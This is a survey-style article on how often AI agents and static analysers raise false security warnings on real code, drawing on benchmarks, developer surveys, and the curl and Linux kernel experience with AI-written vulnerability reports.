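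Li and colleagues ran each language-model tool only once, and a second run might have produced a different list of findings. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* that the security vendor Contrast Security ran one AI scanner three times on identical code and reproduced only 17% of its findings.

### What made the warnings false

Two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours reading 355 warnings and sorted the mistakes by cause into eight groups. Codex then assigned one main cause to each of the 5,896 false warnings. The table lists the five most common causes.

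| Cause | All tools | Claude Code | CodeQL | IRIS (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless point in the code taken for a dangerous one | 63.3% | 41.7% | 16.2% | 55.0% |
| Context cut off at a function boundary | 14.6% | 19.4% | 35.8% | 5.2% |
| Check, clean-up or sanitiser overlooked | 9.2% | 18.4% | 9.4% | 21.3% |
| Impossible order of execution | 6.8% | 14.6% | 15.6% | 8.1% |
| Conditions along the path ignored | 4.2% | 2.9% | 20.2% | 0.9% |

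IRIS illustrates the first cause. Its model marked Java's `Map.put()`, which stores a value in a table in memory, as a place where untrusted data could do harm. IRIS then treated every path from user input to such a call as a possible vulnerability.

Claude Code made the second kind of mistake in the Linux kernel's memory code. It reported a leak because the function `create_cache` could return early without releasing memory it had allocated. When `create_cache` fails, however, its caller runs a clean-up routine that releases the memory. Detectors that classify one function at a time cannot check the caller, but Claude Code could have opened it.

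In one example from Vim, a language model followed an impossible execution path. Vim has two versions of a function that removes a scroll bar, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system, and no build contains both. When analysing two successive calls, the model matched the first to the Haiku version and the second to the Windows version.

The 63.3% overstates how much the first cause, misjudged code points, matters in general. IRIS with its original model, GPT-4, produced 1,870 of the false warnings, and 88% of those had this cause. Without them the share is 52%. The sorting rule also raises the share, because it checks for a misjudged code point first and stops if it finds one, so a warning with two mistakes counts only under that cause. In a sample of 425, people agreed with 87.76% of the causes Codex assigned.

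### The gpac case

CodeQL raised an average of 753 warnings per C and C++ project, almost entirely because of the 6,345 it raised on gpac, a multimedia toolkit. It averaged about 54 on the other eight projects.

A single convention accounts for 4,827 of the gpac warnings. Some gpac functions guarantee a valid pointer when used as intended, so callers don't check the result. CodeQL flagged every one of these calls because it has a rule against leaving a result unchecked when the function might return null. A maintainer could dismiss these warnings together, but a newcomer would first have to discover the convention, perhaps after reading dozens of the warnings.

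The agents mostly avoided this mistake. On gpac, Codex raised 4 warnings, all labelled real, and Claude Code raised 15, of which 4 were false. RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 raised 95, of which 96% were false, so using a capable model was not enough to identify the convention.

CodeQL's other warnings on gpac also suggest that Codex's recall may be low even though only a small share of its reports are false. Codex labelled 24% of the sampled CodeQL warnings real. If the sample is representative, CodeQL's list contains about 1,500 real missing checks, whereas Codex reported only four flaws when run as a scanner. Many of the 1,500 may be harmless in practice, but a team that saw only Codex's four reports would not know about the others.

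### Supplying the project's own functions

Because unfamiliar functions explained so many misses, Li and colleagues gave four tools a list of each project's memory allocation and release functions and repeated the test on the 50 known memory leaks. Codex's recall rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. The tools that start from a fixed list gained much more, with CodeQL rising from 6% to 56% and RepoAudit from 0% to 48%.

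This suggests that much of what a tool lacks on an unseen repository is knowledge that its maintainers already have and could write down in a page. The agents found at least two-thirds of the leaks without help, which shows that they had worked out most of this knowledge themselves.

The result is limited as practical advice because it covers one type of flaw and was obtained with complete lists, which a company scanning an unfamiliar codebase would have to compile itself. The comparison also measures only recall. A complete list should prevent some false alarms, such as those about memory that a project's own function releases, but it also gives a tool more calls that it could wrongly flag. Even with the lists, CodeQL missed 22 of the 50 leaks, because its queries mainly follow memory held by a local variable and stop when the program stores the pointer in a larger structure.

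### Scans with newer models

Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, scanned 20 small open-source web applications in September 2026 with newer models. They all work for Snyk, which sells the static analyser Snyk Code, one of the tools they tested. The team had built working exploits for 108 flaws in these applications. They counted a finding as a match only if it named the right type of flaw and pointed to within two lines of the right places in the code.

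| Tool | Known flaws found, of 108 | Findings reported | Findings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 89 | 425 | 20.9% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 85 | 114 | 74.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 73 | 98 | 74.5% |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 216 | 20.8% |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 267 | 12.7% |

Claude Code's precision of 74.6% is far higher than the 18% to 26% it reached on Li and colleagues' live projects. The newer model is one possible reason. Another is that flaws are much more common in these applications. Some are demonstration programs written to be vulnerable, and the team had AI models plant flaws in others, so each small application has between 2 and 10 flaws. The precision formula implies that the same agent would do worse on ordinary code, where flaws are rarer.

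Codex Security, OpenAI's dedicated scanner, scored lower because of the strict matching rule. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it reported the right type of flaw in the right file 80 times, but it often pointed to the start of the function instead of the dangerous line. Unmatched findings weren't necessarily false. Tal and colleagues examined 15 that several AI tools had reported but Snyk Code had not, and judged 13 of them real.

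They also found that an agent can keep its findings precise by leaving out some flaws. The built-in instructions for Claude Code's security review exclude one type of flaw and allow two others only when the model's confidence is extremely high. Of the 20 flaws of these three types, Opus 5 found 9 with those instructions and 16 with a general audit prompt. Its recall on other flaws was nearly the same with both.

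*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested how completely agents cover a repository, using ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. The study took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. An agent asked to audit a whole repository in one session found fewer than 1% of them. Running a separate session on each small group of files raised recall about tenfold. Li and colleagues' agents each averaged fewer than six warnings per project, so they too may have left most of the code unexamined.

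With the files divided, the best of the ten models found 20.8% of the bugs. Higher effort settings produced more findings, but not more accurate ones. GPT-5.6 Sol reported 3,903 findings at low effort, of which 7.5% matched a fixed bug, and 8,285 at high effort (about 414 per repository), of which 6.7% matched.

Fewer than 10% of the agents' findings matched known fixes, but a panel of language models judged about 85% of the findings to be real bugs. One of the researchers graded 180 of them blind and agreed with the panel in 93% of the cases that neither left undecided. The agents had mostly found bugs that maintainers hadn't fixed and perhaps never would. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect tool, reporting exactly the bugs that maintainers would repair over five to ten years, would match only 26% to 47% of the time. Precision measured against known fixes can therefore understate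 an agent's accuracy by a factor of ten. The 85% figure doesn't apply to security scans, because ordinary bugs are much more common than vulnerabilities.

Private code is a stricter test of transfer than public code, because a model is unlikely to have seen it in training. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested agents on 49 confirmed flaws in the code of their employer, Airbnb. They gave the agents the repository as it stood just before each fix. Sonnet 4.6 found 71% of the flaws, GPT-5.5 found 61% and Opus 4.7 found 37%. A blind scan would probably find fewer, because the agents started from a list of modified files and the prompt included examples of flaws common at the company.

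Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri chose not to measure precision because their list includes only reported flaws. When Sonnet 4.6 missed the known flaw, it reported five others on average. In one case, it missed a flaw that exposed private messages but reported missing permission checks on five related parts of the same service. Those reports might be real vulnerabilities or false alarms.

### Why reproducing known flaws doesn't measure false alarms

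Developers often cite a model's score on CyberGym as evidence of its security skill. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, each built around a known flaw. The agent receives the code and, in most versions of the task, some description of the flaw. It has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and the benchmark runs the program on that input to check whether it fails as expected.

CyberGym measures a useful skill, but every task contains a vulnerability, so it does not test whether an agent raises false alarms when there is none. The agent is also given a description of the vulnerability, which removes the hardest part of a scan, deciding where to look among thousands of functions. A wrong attempt does almost no harm because the program runs without failing, whereas a wrong warning takes up a person's time. An agent could therefore score highly on CyberGym and still send maintainers many false reports.

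Several newer benchmarks are closer to real work but still don't count false alarms. In Ji, Liu and colleagues' *VulnGym* (2026), agents read a published security advisory and have to locate the flaw in the repository. The best combination of agent and model located 7 of the 31 hardest flaws. Scores for this task count the known flaws an agent finds, and extra reports don't lower them.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give agents 265 real code changes that introduced a vulnerability, with no hint of what is wrong. Among recent models, Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, GPT-6 sol 76.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0%. In 68% of misses, the agent had reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. The agents also reviewed a repaired version of each change, and none of their reports on these versions counted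 as describing the old flaw. But Yang and colleagues point out that this check covers only one flaw per change. The agents still filed reports on many repaired versions, and nobody has established how many of those reports were false.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REVELIO*, searched 100 of CyberGym's projects for any memory error, not just the one in the task. In their system, Revelio, cheap models list suspicious places in every source file, and a stronger model writes an input to trigger each of the most promising ones. Revelio reports a flaw only if running the program on that input sets off a sanitizer, a tool that detects misuse of memory as the program runs. It found 175 flaws in the 100 projects, while Claude Code with Opus 4.7 found 55 and Codex with GPT-5.5 found 39 at similar cost. In seven other projects that automated testing had covered for five to eight years, Revelio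 found 19 new flaws for about $300 in all.

Hou and colleagues report no false positives for Revelio and a substantial rate for the two agents. Revelio's result follows largely from its rule of reporting a flaw only when it has a working demonstration. It therefore misses flaws it can't trigger and any flaws in code that the project's existing test programs don't reach. The rule also works only where a program can detect the failure automatically. A sanitizer won't detect that a web application is showing one customer another customer's invoices, for example, so someone still has to read the warning and decide whether it is correct.

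## Developer studies and long-running scanning programmes

Developers will keep using a code scanner only if most of its warnings are worth their time. Fewer than half the developers in a Microsoft survey would accept a tool if 15% of its warnings were false. Google allows its code-review checks a false-warning rate of 10%, and the makers of the static analyser Coverity saw people ignore it once more than about 30% of its reports were false. The detector described earlier, which finds 9 vulnerabilities among about 700 alerts, far exceeds these limits. So did Claude Code on Li and colleagues' live projects, where 79% of its warnings were false. But the limits come from tools that check written rules and mostly look for ordinary bugs, so they apply only partly to learned vulnerability detectors.

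### Three meanings of "false positive"

A developer who calls an alert a false positive may mean that it is wrong, that it is correct but no attacker could exploit the flaw, or that it is correct but not worth fixing.

Claude Code's report of a leak in the Linux kernel's memory code was wrong because the calling function releases the memory. DeepVulGuard's alert about a redirect to an address stored in a database described the code correctly, but only the company's own systems could write to that database. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) report that some potential Coverity customers did not care about correct alerts. When shown clear memory errors in important code, these customers shrugged and replied that the program would crash and somebody would call.

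Google counts a warning as an effective false positive if developers take no positive action after seeing it (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*). By this definition, a correct warning is a false positive if the developer doesn't understand it and ignores it, while a wrong warning is not if it leads the developer to improve the code. Google's book on software engineering gives the example of an analyser that flags a Java method called `contains`, which searches by value but which programmers mistake for a search by key. Even a programmer who meant to search by value can make the code clearer by writing `containsValue`.

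The false-positive rate can vary greatly with the definition used. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a static analyser for Java. They filed bug reports for 1,746 (44%) and fixed 640 (16%). The false-positive rate was 56% if a bug report means that an engineer believed the warning, and the effective rate was 84% if only a fix counts as positive action.

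Li and colleagues and Leano's team both defined false warnings more narrowly than Google does. Neither counted warnings about flaws that maintainers would choose not to fix as false, so a development team would probably see a higher rate of effective false positives.

### What developers say about warnings

In *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers. Sixteen were professionals at one large company and four were graduate students with industry experience. All of them thought the tools were worth using, but 14 complained about the output, including false positives and long lists without context. One said of such a list, "whenever I just look at it I'm like ehhh forget this". Nineteen had trouble with warnings that didn't explain what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do instead. Some thought false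 positives would be less of a burden if tools presented their results better. The interviews covered only developers who had used static analysis.

Christakis and Bird (2016) invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey for *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* and received 375 responses. When asked for the largest share of false results they would tolerate, 90% of respondents accepted 5%, 47% accepted 15% and 24% accepted 20%. The paper calls this the false-positive rate, but it is a false discovery rate. Christakis and Bird advise designers to aim for no more than 15–20%, although about three-quarters of respondents would not accept 20%.

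Other answers in the same survey were less strict about false alarms. When forced to choose, 49.3% of respondents preferred fewer false alarms even if the tool missed some real issues, and 50.7% preferred to find more issues. False positives ranked third among 15 pain points, behind unwanted checks that were on by default and unclear messages. Only 9% of respondents had stopped using analysers. Their main reasons were a change in team policy, a move to another team or company, and the lack of a suitable tool. Developers may therefore tolerate more false alarms than they say they would. They may also leave a tool running but stop reading its warnings, as one respondent said many colleagues did.

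*Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on static security scanners. Over two-thirds reported false positives as a recurring problem for developers, nearly twice as many as mentioned the next most common complaint, poor output. These figures count papers rather than developers, and researchers who work on false positives have a reason to mention them.

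Evidence about warnings from language models is more recent and less direct. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Developers who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty than others keeping up with the volume of changes. This is only a correlation, and teams with the most changes may also be the most likely to use AI review. The study covers code review in general, so it provides little evidence about security alerts.

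### Limits that companies have set

Coverity's sales trials were much like a detector's first run on an unseen project. An engineer ran the tool on a potential customer's code, often millions of lines, and presented the results almost immediately, with no time to select the best ones. Bessey and colleagues found that false-positive rates above 30% easily led people to ignore the tool and miss real bugs among the false ones. People also began to label complex bugs as false, which lowered their trust further. The company aimed for a rate below 20% on its established checkers, and when it had to choose, it usually put reducing false positives ahead of finding more bugs.

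Bessey and colleagues suggest that people may dismiss a tool if the first three or so reports are all false. If reports appear in random order, the chance that the first three are all false is roughly the cube of the false discovery rate. That chance is 0.8% when 20% of reports are false, 2.7% at 30% and 12.5% at 50%. For the detector with 9 real findings among 702 alerts, it is 96%.

Google allows no effective false positives from a check that stops code from compiling, but up to 10% from one that comments during code review. Sadowski and colleagues say the lead author chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", although it seems to satisfy developers and is similar to limits at other companies.

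To enforce its limit on effective false positives, Google puts two buttons on each code-review warning, "Please fix" and "Not useful", and disables an analyser when too many clicks are "Not useful". In early 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times, less than 5% of the total. The true share of effective false positives is probably higher, because a developer who ignores a warning may click neither button.

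| Setting | Limit on the share of false warnings | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google, compiler errors | 0% | Company rule |
| Google, code review | 10% | Company rule, at first somewhat arbitrary |
| Microsoft developers | 5% for nine in ten, 15% for about half | Survey answers |
| Coverity, established checkers | 20% | Company target |
| Coverity, point at which people ignore the tool | About 30% | Experience with customers |

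### When and where a warning appears

A warning's usefulness can depend on when a developer sees it. In 2006, Google began running FindBugs every night and listing the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard because it was outside their usual work. After a week of reviewing FindBugs warnings in 2009, a small team added the tool's comments to code reviews. Google stopped posting these comments in 2011, partly because effective false positives had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

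Facebook saw a larger difference with Infer, an analyser that can follow a bug across several functions. At first, the Infer team ran it every night on the whole Android app and assigned 20 to 30 warnings to the developers best placed to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false, but developers fixed almost none. When warnings from the same analysis appeared as comments on proposed changes during code review instead, developers fixed more than 70% of them. Facebook's developers explained that a comment during review concerns code they are already thinking about, while a nightly report interrupts other work and may reach someone who has nothing to do with the code.

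Bugs also take longer to fix later in development. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) reports that a fix takes minutes while an engineer is writing the code, hours during review and sometimes days after release. Warnings about older code are less likely to matter to developers. In a Google survey, developers considered 74% of the problems flagged at compile time to be real, compared with 21% of those found in checked-in code, where testing and review have usually already caught the serious errors.

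The first scan of an unfamiliar repository is at a disadvantage because its alerts arrive together and concern old code whose authors may have left. Bessey and colleagues report that many companies with more than about 1,000 existing bugs record them and fix only new ones. Würth Phoenix's AI-DO avoids much of this problem by checking only functions that a pull request adds or changes.

### What 700 alerts cost to check

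Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, interviewed developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent and found that checking one static-analysis alarm took 10 to 20 minutes on average. Tencent's reviewers check an alarm again if the first reviewer thinks it is false.

At 15 minutes each, the 702 alerts from the earlier example would take about 176 hours to check, or 22 eight-hour days. They contain 9 real vulnerabilities, so each one costs 19.5 hours. At 10 minutes per alert the figure would be 13 hours, and at 20 minutes it would be 26. In general, if t is the time per alert and P is precision,

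time per real finding = t / P

| Precision | False discovery rate | Time per real finding, at 15 minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 98.7% | 19.5 hours |
| 10% | 90% | 2.5 hours |
| 25% | 75% | 1 hour |
| 50% | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 70% | 30% | 21 minutes |
| 90% | 10% | 17 minutes |

Raising precision from 1.3% to 10% saves 17 hours of checking per real finding, whereas raising it from 70% to 90% saves less than five minutes. Checking time alone therefore can't explain why Google limits false positives to 10%, or why people stopped paying attention to Coverity's alerts when 30% were false. A better explanation is that people stop reading carefully when they expect the next alert to be false.

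Security teams call this alert fatigue. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) describes developers who lose trust in their tools and, when faced with thousands of warnings, silence them. Guo and Engler (2009) quote a developer who skipped several Coverity reports because they looked hard to diagnose or seemed to be false positives. Fatigue also increases the review time per vulnerability found. If tired reviewers wrongly dismissed 3 of the 9 real vulnerabilities flagged in the example, each one they recognised would take about 29 hours of review. The calculation leaves out the 11 vulnerabilities that the detector never flagged.

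### Showing only the top-ranked alerts

If a detector scores each function, a team can check only the highest-scoring alerts. Suppose the team checks the top 70 of the 702 alerts, which takes 17.5 hours. The table shows three hypothetical cases for how many of the 9 real findings are among those 70.

| Real findings in the top 70 | Hours per real finding, top 70 | Hours per real finding, other 632 |
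|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on average (scores carry no information) | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 26.3 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 39.5 |

Ranking reduces the review effort per vulnerability found only if real vulnerabilities tend to score higher than false alarms. If they do, each further vulnerability takes more effort to find, which gives the team a reason to stop partway down the list. Any real vulnerabilities below that point go unreviewed.

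Results from detectors tested on PrimeVul suggest a smaller gain than the table's best case. With their false-positive rate limited to 0.5%, these detectors would raise 102 alerts and find about 2 of the 20 vulnerabilities. Checking the alerts would take about 25 hours, or 13 hours per vulnerability found. The comparison is rough because a different model raised the 702 alerts.

Du and colleagues tested language models as filters for 433 alarms from Tencent's own static analyser, of which 328 (76%) were false. The best filters, which combined a language model with static analysis, removed 94–98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real ones. None of the methods tested cost more than $0.12 per alarm.

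If such a filter worked equally well on the 702 alerts and kept all 9 real findings, 14 to 42 false alerts would remain, and reviewers would spend 38 to 85 minutes per real finding confirmed. Running the model would cost at most $84. These estimates are probably optimistic, because the Tencent test covered only three types of ordinary bug and excluded alarms whose surrounding code was unavailable. *Memoir* (2026) observes that existing methods for identifying false positives often work less well on unseen projects, so the filter, like the detector, can perform worse on them.

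### What carries over to learned detectors

People probably take about as long to check an alert from a learned detector as one from a static analyser, and false alarms are likely to reduce their trust in either tool. However, several of the remedies in these accounts depend on written rules.

When one of Google's checks is noisy, the team can switch it off and leave the others running. A model that outputs only "vulnerable" or "harmless" has no separate checks to switch off. The user can raise its threshold, but that also hides real findings.

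Developers also expect a tool to give the same results each time. Coverity tried to keep changes in its reported bugs below 5% from one release to the next, and it banned random choices in the analysis. Some Microsoft developers told Christakis and Bird that changing results make it hard to tell whether they have fixed an issue. The AI scanner that Contrast Security tested reproduced few of its findings from one run to the next. With such a tool, an alert may disappear without a fix, and a dismissed alert may come back in a different form.

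Warnings are harder to explain with function classifiers and may be easier to explain with language models. For years, Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors, which depend on the timing of several threads, because users found the reports too hard to understand. A function classifier's score for a whole function gives developers even less explanation. A language model can describe the suspected flaw and suggest a repair, which would address the most common complaint in Johnson and colleagues' interviews. But a convincing explanation of a flaw that doesn't exist could take longer to disprove.

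### Security teams and other developers

None of these studies measured how many false alarms a security team will accept from a learned detector. The Microsoft figures are what developers said they would tolerate, while Google and Coverity set limits for their own tools. These companies also had specialists who could improve a noisy check, and a small open-source project may not.

A security team has good reason to accept more false alarms than a developer who is waiting to merge a change. At 25% precision, the team would spend about an hour per real vulnerability, which may be less than a manual audit would take. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a research survey, describes a study in which developers engaged much more with scanner findings if their project had a dedicated security engineer or similar specialist.

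Facebook divided the work in this way for Zoncolan, a rule-based analyser that searches its web code for security and privacy flaws. Security engineers could see every alarm from scans of the whole codebase. Zoncolan checked proposed changes for only about a third of the alarm categories, and most of those alarms went first to a security engineer on call. It commented directly to developers only in categories that were rarely wrong. Over six months, it found more severe flaws than either manual security reviews or reports from outside researchers. However, its rules were written for Facebook's own code, and the company's security engineers reported false alarms so that the team could refine the rules, whereas a detector on an unseen repository starts without that feedback.

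## What maintainers and vendors report from AI scanning

Since spring 2026, most AI-written security reports to large open-source projects have described real defects. In curl, which has the fullest public record, maintainers still confirm only about one report in seven as a vulnerability. Vendors publish confirmation rates of around 90% for their own scanners, but their reviewers accept many findings that a maintainer would not call vulnerabilities.

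### curl's bug bounty and what followed

curl is a program and library for transferring data over networks. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. For nearly seven years the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine vulnerabilities. During 2025 it received more and more reports that a language model had written and nobody had checked, often about flaws that didn't exist. The software company Pinggy writes on its blog that the share of reports curl confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from about 15% to under 5%.

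LWN, a news site that covers Linux, reports that Stenberg added a form asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming deterred some people, but too few. curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026, after it had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

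In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the share of reports confirmed was back at 15–16%, about the 2024 level, and that reports were arriving at roughly twice the 2025 rate. In October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months.

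Ending the bounty removed one reason to send junk, but it can't be the whole explanation. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, git and Python, said they saw the same trend. Better models are the more likely cause.

The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities, 15%, is the same as before, but in May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. At one report a day, the maintainers confirm about one vulnerability a week and work through six other reports. Many of those six describe real but harmless bugs. Stenberg counted about 43% of reports earlier in 2026 as what curl calls "just a bug". If 15% were vulnerabilities, roughly two-fifths of reports identified no new defect, because they were either wrong or duplicates.

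curl accepted no vulnerability reports at all between 1 July and 3 August 2026. Pinggy blames invented reports for the pause. But Stenberg had written in April that these were no longer a problem, and in May that the flood of good reports was taking almost all his time, so overload is the likelier reason.

After the pause, curl still received about ten new reports a day for several days in late October, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. Stenberg announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that, from 26 October, people must post any flaw of low or medium severity as a public issue, where volunteers can help assess and fix it. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. He accepts that the policy gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws.

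Stenberg also says AI tools produce many reports in which a model has tried odd sequences of curl's options until something unexpected happened, though no real application would use those sequences. curl can't simply ignore the least serious vulnerabilities, because a reporter can appeal and another organisation will then issue the CVE number. His answer is to reject more of these reports on the ground that the flaws harm no user.

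The flow of reports has since varied. In the week to 21 November, curl received eight reports and confirmed none as a vulnerability, according to that week's newsletter. This is weak evidence of a decline in quality, because even if 15% of reports were still being confirmed, a batch of eight would contain no vulnerability about 27% of the time.

### The Linux kernel's security list

Linux kernel developers describe the same change from invented reports to real ones. In April 2026, Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, said the number of reports had risen from two or three a week two years earlier to between five and ten a day. He said the increase in 2025 was worthless AI-written text, but by 2026 most reports were correct and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

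Duplicate reports became the main burden. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, wrote in May that AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" (reproduced in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, 2026). Different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, and developers spent their time forwarding reports or replying that the bug had been fixed weeks earlier.

Duplicate reports take up a team's time as false alarms do, though they are not false alarms by most definitions. If ten people send the same correct report, the team reads ten reports to make one repair, as it would with one correct report and nine false ones. Duplicates are usually quicker to recognise, however.

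Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, said in an August 2026 talk that even with the best models, between a quarter and a third of reported bugs don't exist. *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026) summarises the talk in French. The figure is a false discovery rate estimated by an experienced maintainer, not a published count. It is close to the 30% at which Coverity's customers began to ignore its warnings. Kroah-Hartman added that telling real bugs from false ones takes great skill with the code. The kernel team therefore asks reporters to send a fix with each report, which shifts part of the checking to them.

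The number of fixes suggests that many reports are real. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a graph that Kroah-Hartman published in August. Kernel versions 6.9 to 6.19 each fixed about 500 flaws with CVE numbers, version 7.0 fixed more than 1,000 and version 7.2 fixed more than 1,500. Many of these flaws were old. The counts don't show how dangerous the flaws are, because kernel developers assign CVE numbers liberally.

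By December the team had rewritten its rules. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, reports that people must treat any bug they found with AI help as already public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs within a day. Reporters post the fix openly and send the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, privately to the maintainers. Newcomers send one report and wait for someone to approve its form before sending more. If a reporter doesn't answer the team's questions for seven days, the team will probably drop the report.

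### A generous search followed by separate checks

Vendors' systems reduce the false alarms that reach maintainers by separating the search for vulnerabilities from the checking of findings. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (May 2026) describes one system, code-named MDASH, that uses more than 100 specialised agents running on several models.

Some agents first map the parts of a program that an attacker can reach. Auditor agents then read the code and propose flaws, each with a hypothesis and evidence. Other agents argue for and against each proposal, which gains credibility if the opposing agent can't refute it. The system merges proposals that describe the same flaw. Finally, where the type of flaw allows it, an agent writes an input to trigger the flaw and runs the program on it with a memory checker to detect the failure.

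The search has to propose many possible flaws because later checks examine only what it proposes. One flaw that MDASH helped to find in Windows involves code in six files, so an auditor that reported only what it could prove from one file would have missed it. A service that negotiates encrypted connections copies a record byte for byte, including a pointer to a block of memory. Because both copies hold the same pointer, the service releases the block twice, and an attacker can trigger this with two network packets. Code elsewhere in the program handles the same kind of copy correctly.

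The effect of checking on precision follows from the odds formula. If a check passes a share a of the real findings and a share b of the false ones, then

odds after = odds before × a / b

and recall falls to a times its previous value. Take a repository of 20,000 functions with 20 vulnerable ones. Suppose that the first search finds 18 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless functions. A debate between agents then passes 15 of the 18 real findings and 5% of the false ones, and a reproducing test passes 12 of those 15 and 2% of the remaining false ones. These rates are invented for illustration.

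| Stage | Real findings | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Review time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 18 | 999 | 1.8% | 90% | 254 hours |
| After the debate | 15 | 50 | 23% | 75% | 16 hours |
| After the reproducing test | 12 | 1 | 92% | 60% | 3 hours |

The two checks raise precision from under 2% to 92% but discard 6 of the 18 real findings. Maintainers see only the findings in the last row. Nobody would know about the six discarded flaws unless someone reviewed the rejected findings, which is the work the checks were meant to save.

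The second check achieves this only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. If the debating agents and the agent that writes the test make the same error about the program, a false alarm that survives one check is more likely to survive the other. Using different models, as MDASH does, should reduce this problem. Running the program reduces it further because the result doesn't depend on a model's output, but many flaws, such as a missing permission check, can't be tested this way.

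Peter Stöckli, a researcher at GitHub Security Lab, GitHub's vulnerability research team, describes how the team uses AI agents in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026). The agents first list a program's entry points and what each is meant to do, because a function that runs commands is harmless in a library that exists to run commands. A researcher then validates every report before sending it, and each report includes a demonstration of the flaw. Stöckli says the team tries to take on the burden of false positives itself.

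Maintainers fix 95% of the flaws that the lab reports. This rate covers only findings that passed both the agents' filters and a researcher's review, and it partly reflects the researchers' help in writing and testing the repairs.

### What Microsoft, GitHub and Anthropic have counted

Microsoft tested MDASH on an unpublished device driver that it uses in job interviews, so no model should have seen the code in training. The company had planted 21 flaws in the driver, and MDASH found all of them with no false alarms in that run. With only 21 reports, the false discovery rate could still be as high as about 15% (Wilson interval). Precision would also be lower on ordinary code, which has far fewer flaws for its size.

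MDASH also helped Microsoft's engineers find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* points out that Microsoft published neither a false-positive rate nor the number of candidates behind the 16. The findings show that the system can find serious flaws in closely reviewed code, but its precision there could be anywhere from very low to nearly perfect. Microsoft's CyberGym score of 88.45% doesn't measure false positives on flawless code, because every task in that benchmark contains a flaw.

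GitHub and Microsoft later used MDASH on open-source code. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports, sent privately to six projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the raw findings became reports. The rest were not necessarily false, since merging duplicates also reduces the number of findings. The number of flaws that maintainers accepted may differ from the 99 reports sent.

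Anthropic has published more of the intermediate numbers. Its Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company held back from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model.

eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the figures for May 2026. Of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, outside firms or Anthropic confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real. They agreed that 1,094 (62%) were high or critical, so more than a third of the findings that a team would have handled first were either false or less serious than the rating.

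By 2 November, the dashboard of Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates from its models. Six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. The count of valid findings includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic calls this count only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable. It had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 of them without the firms' check, and maintainers had patched 629 (12%). Patches take time, so this percentage will rise, and it doesn't measure precision.

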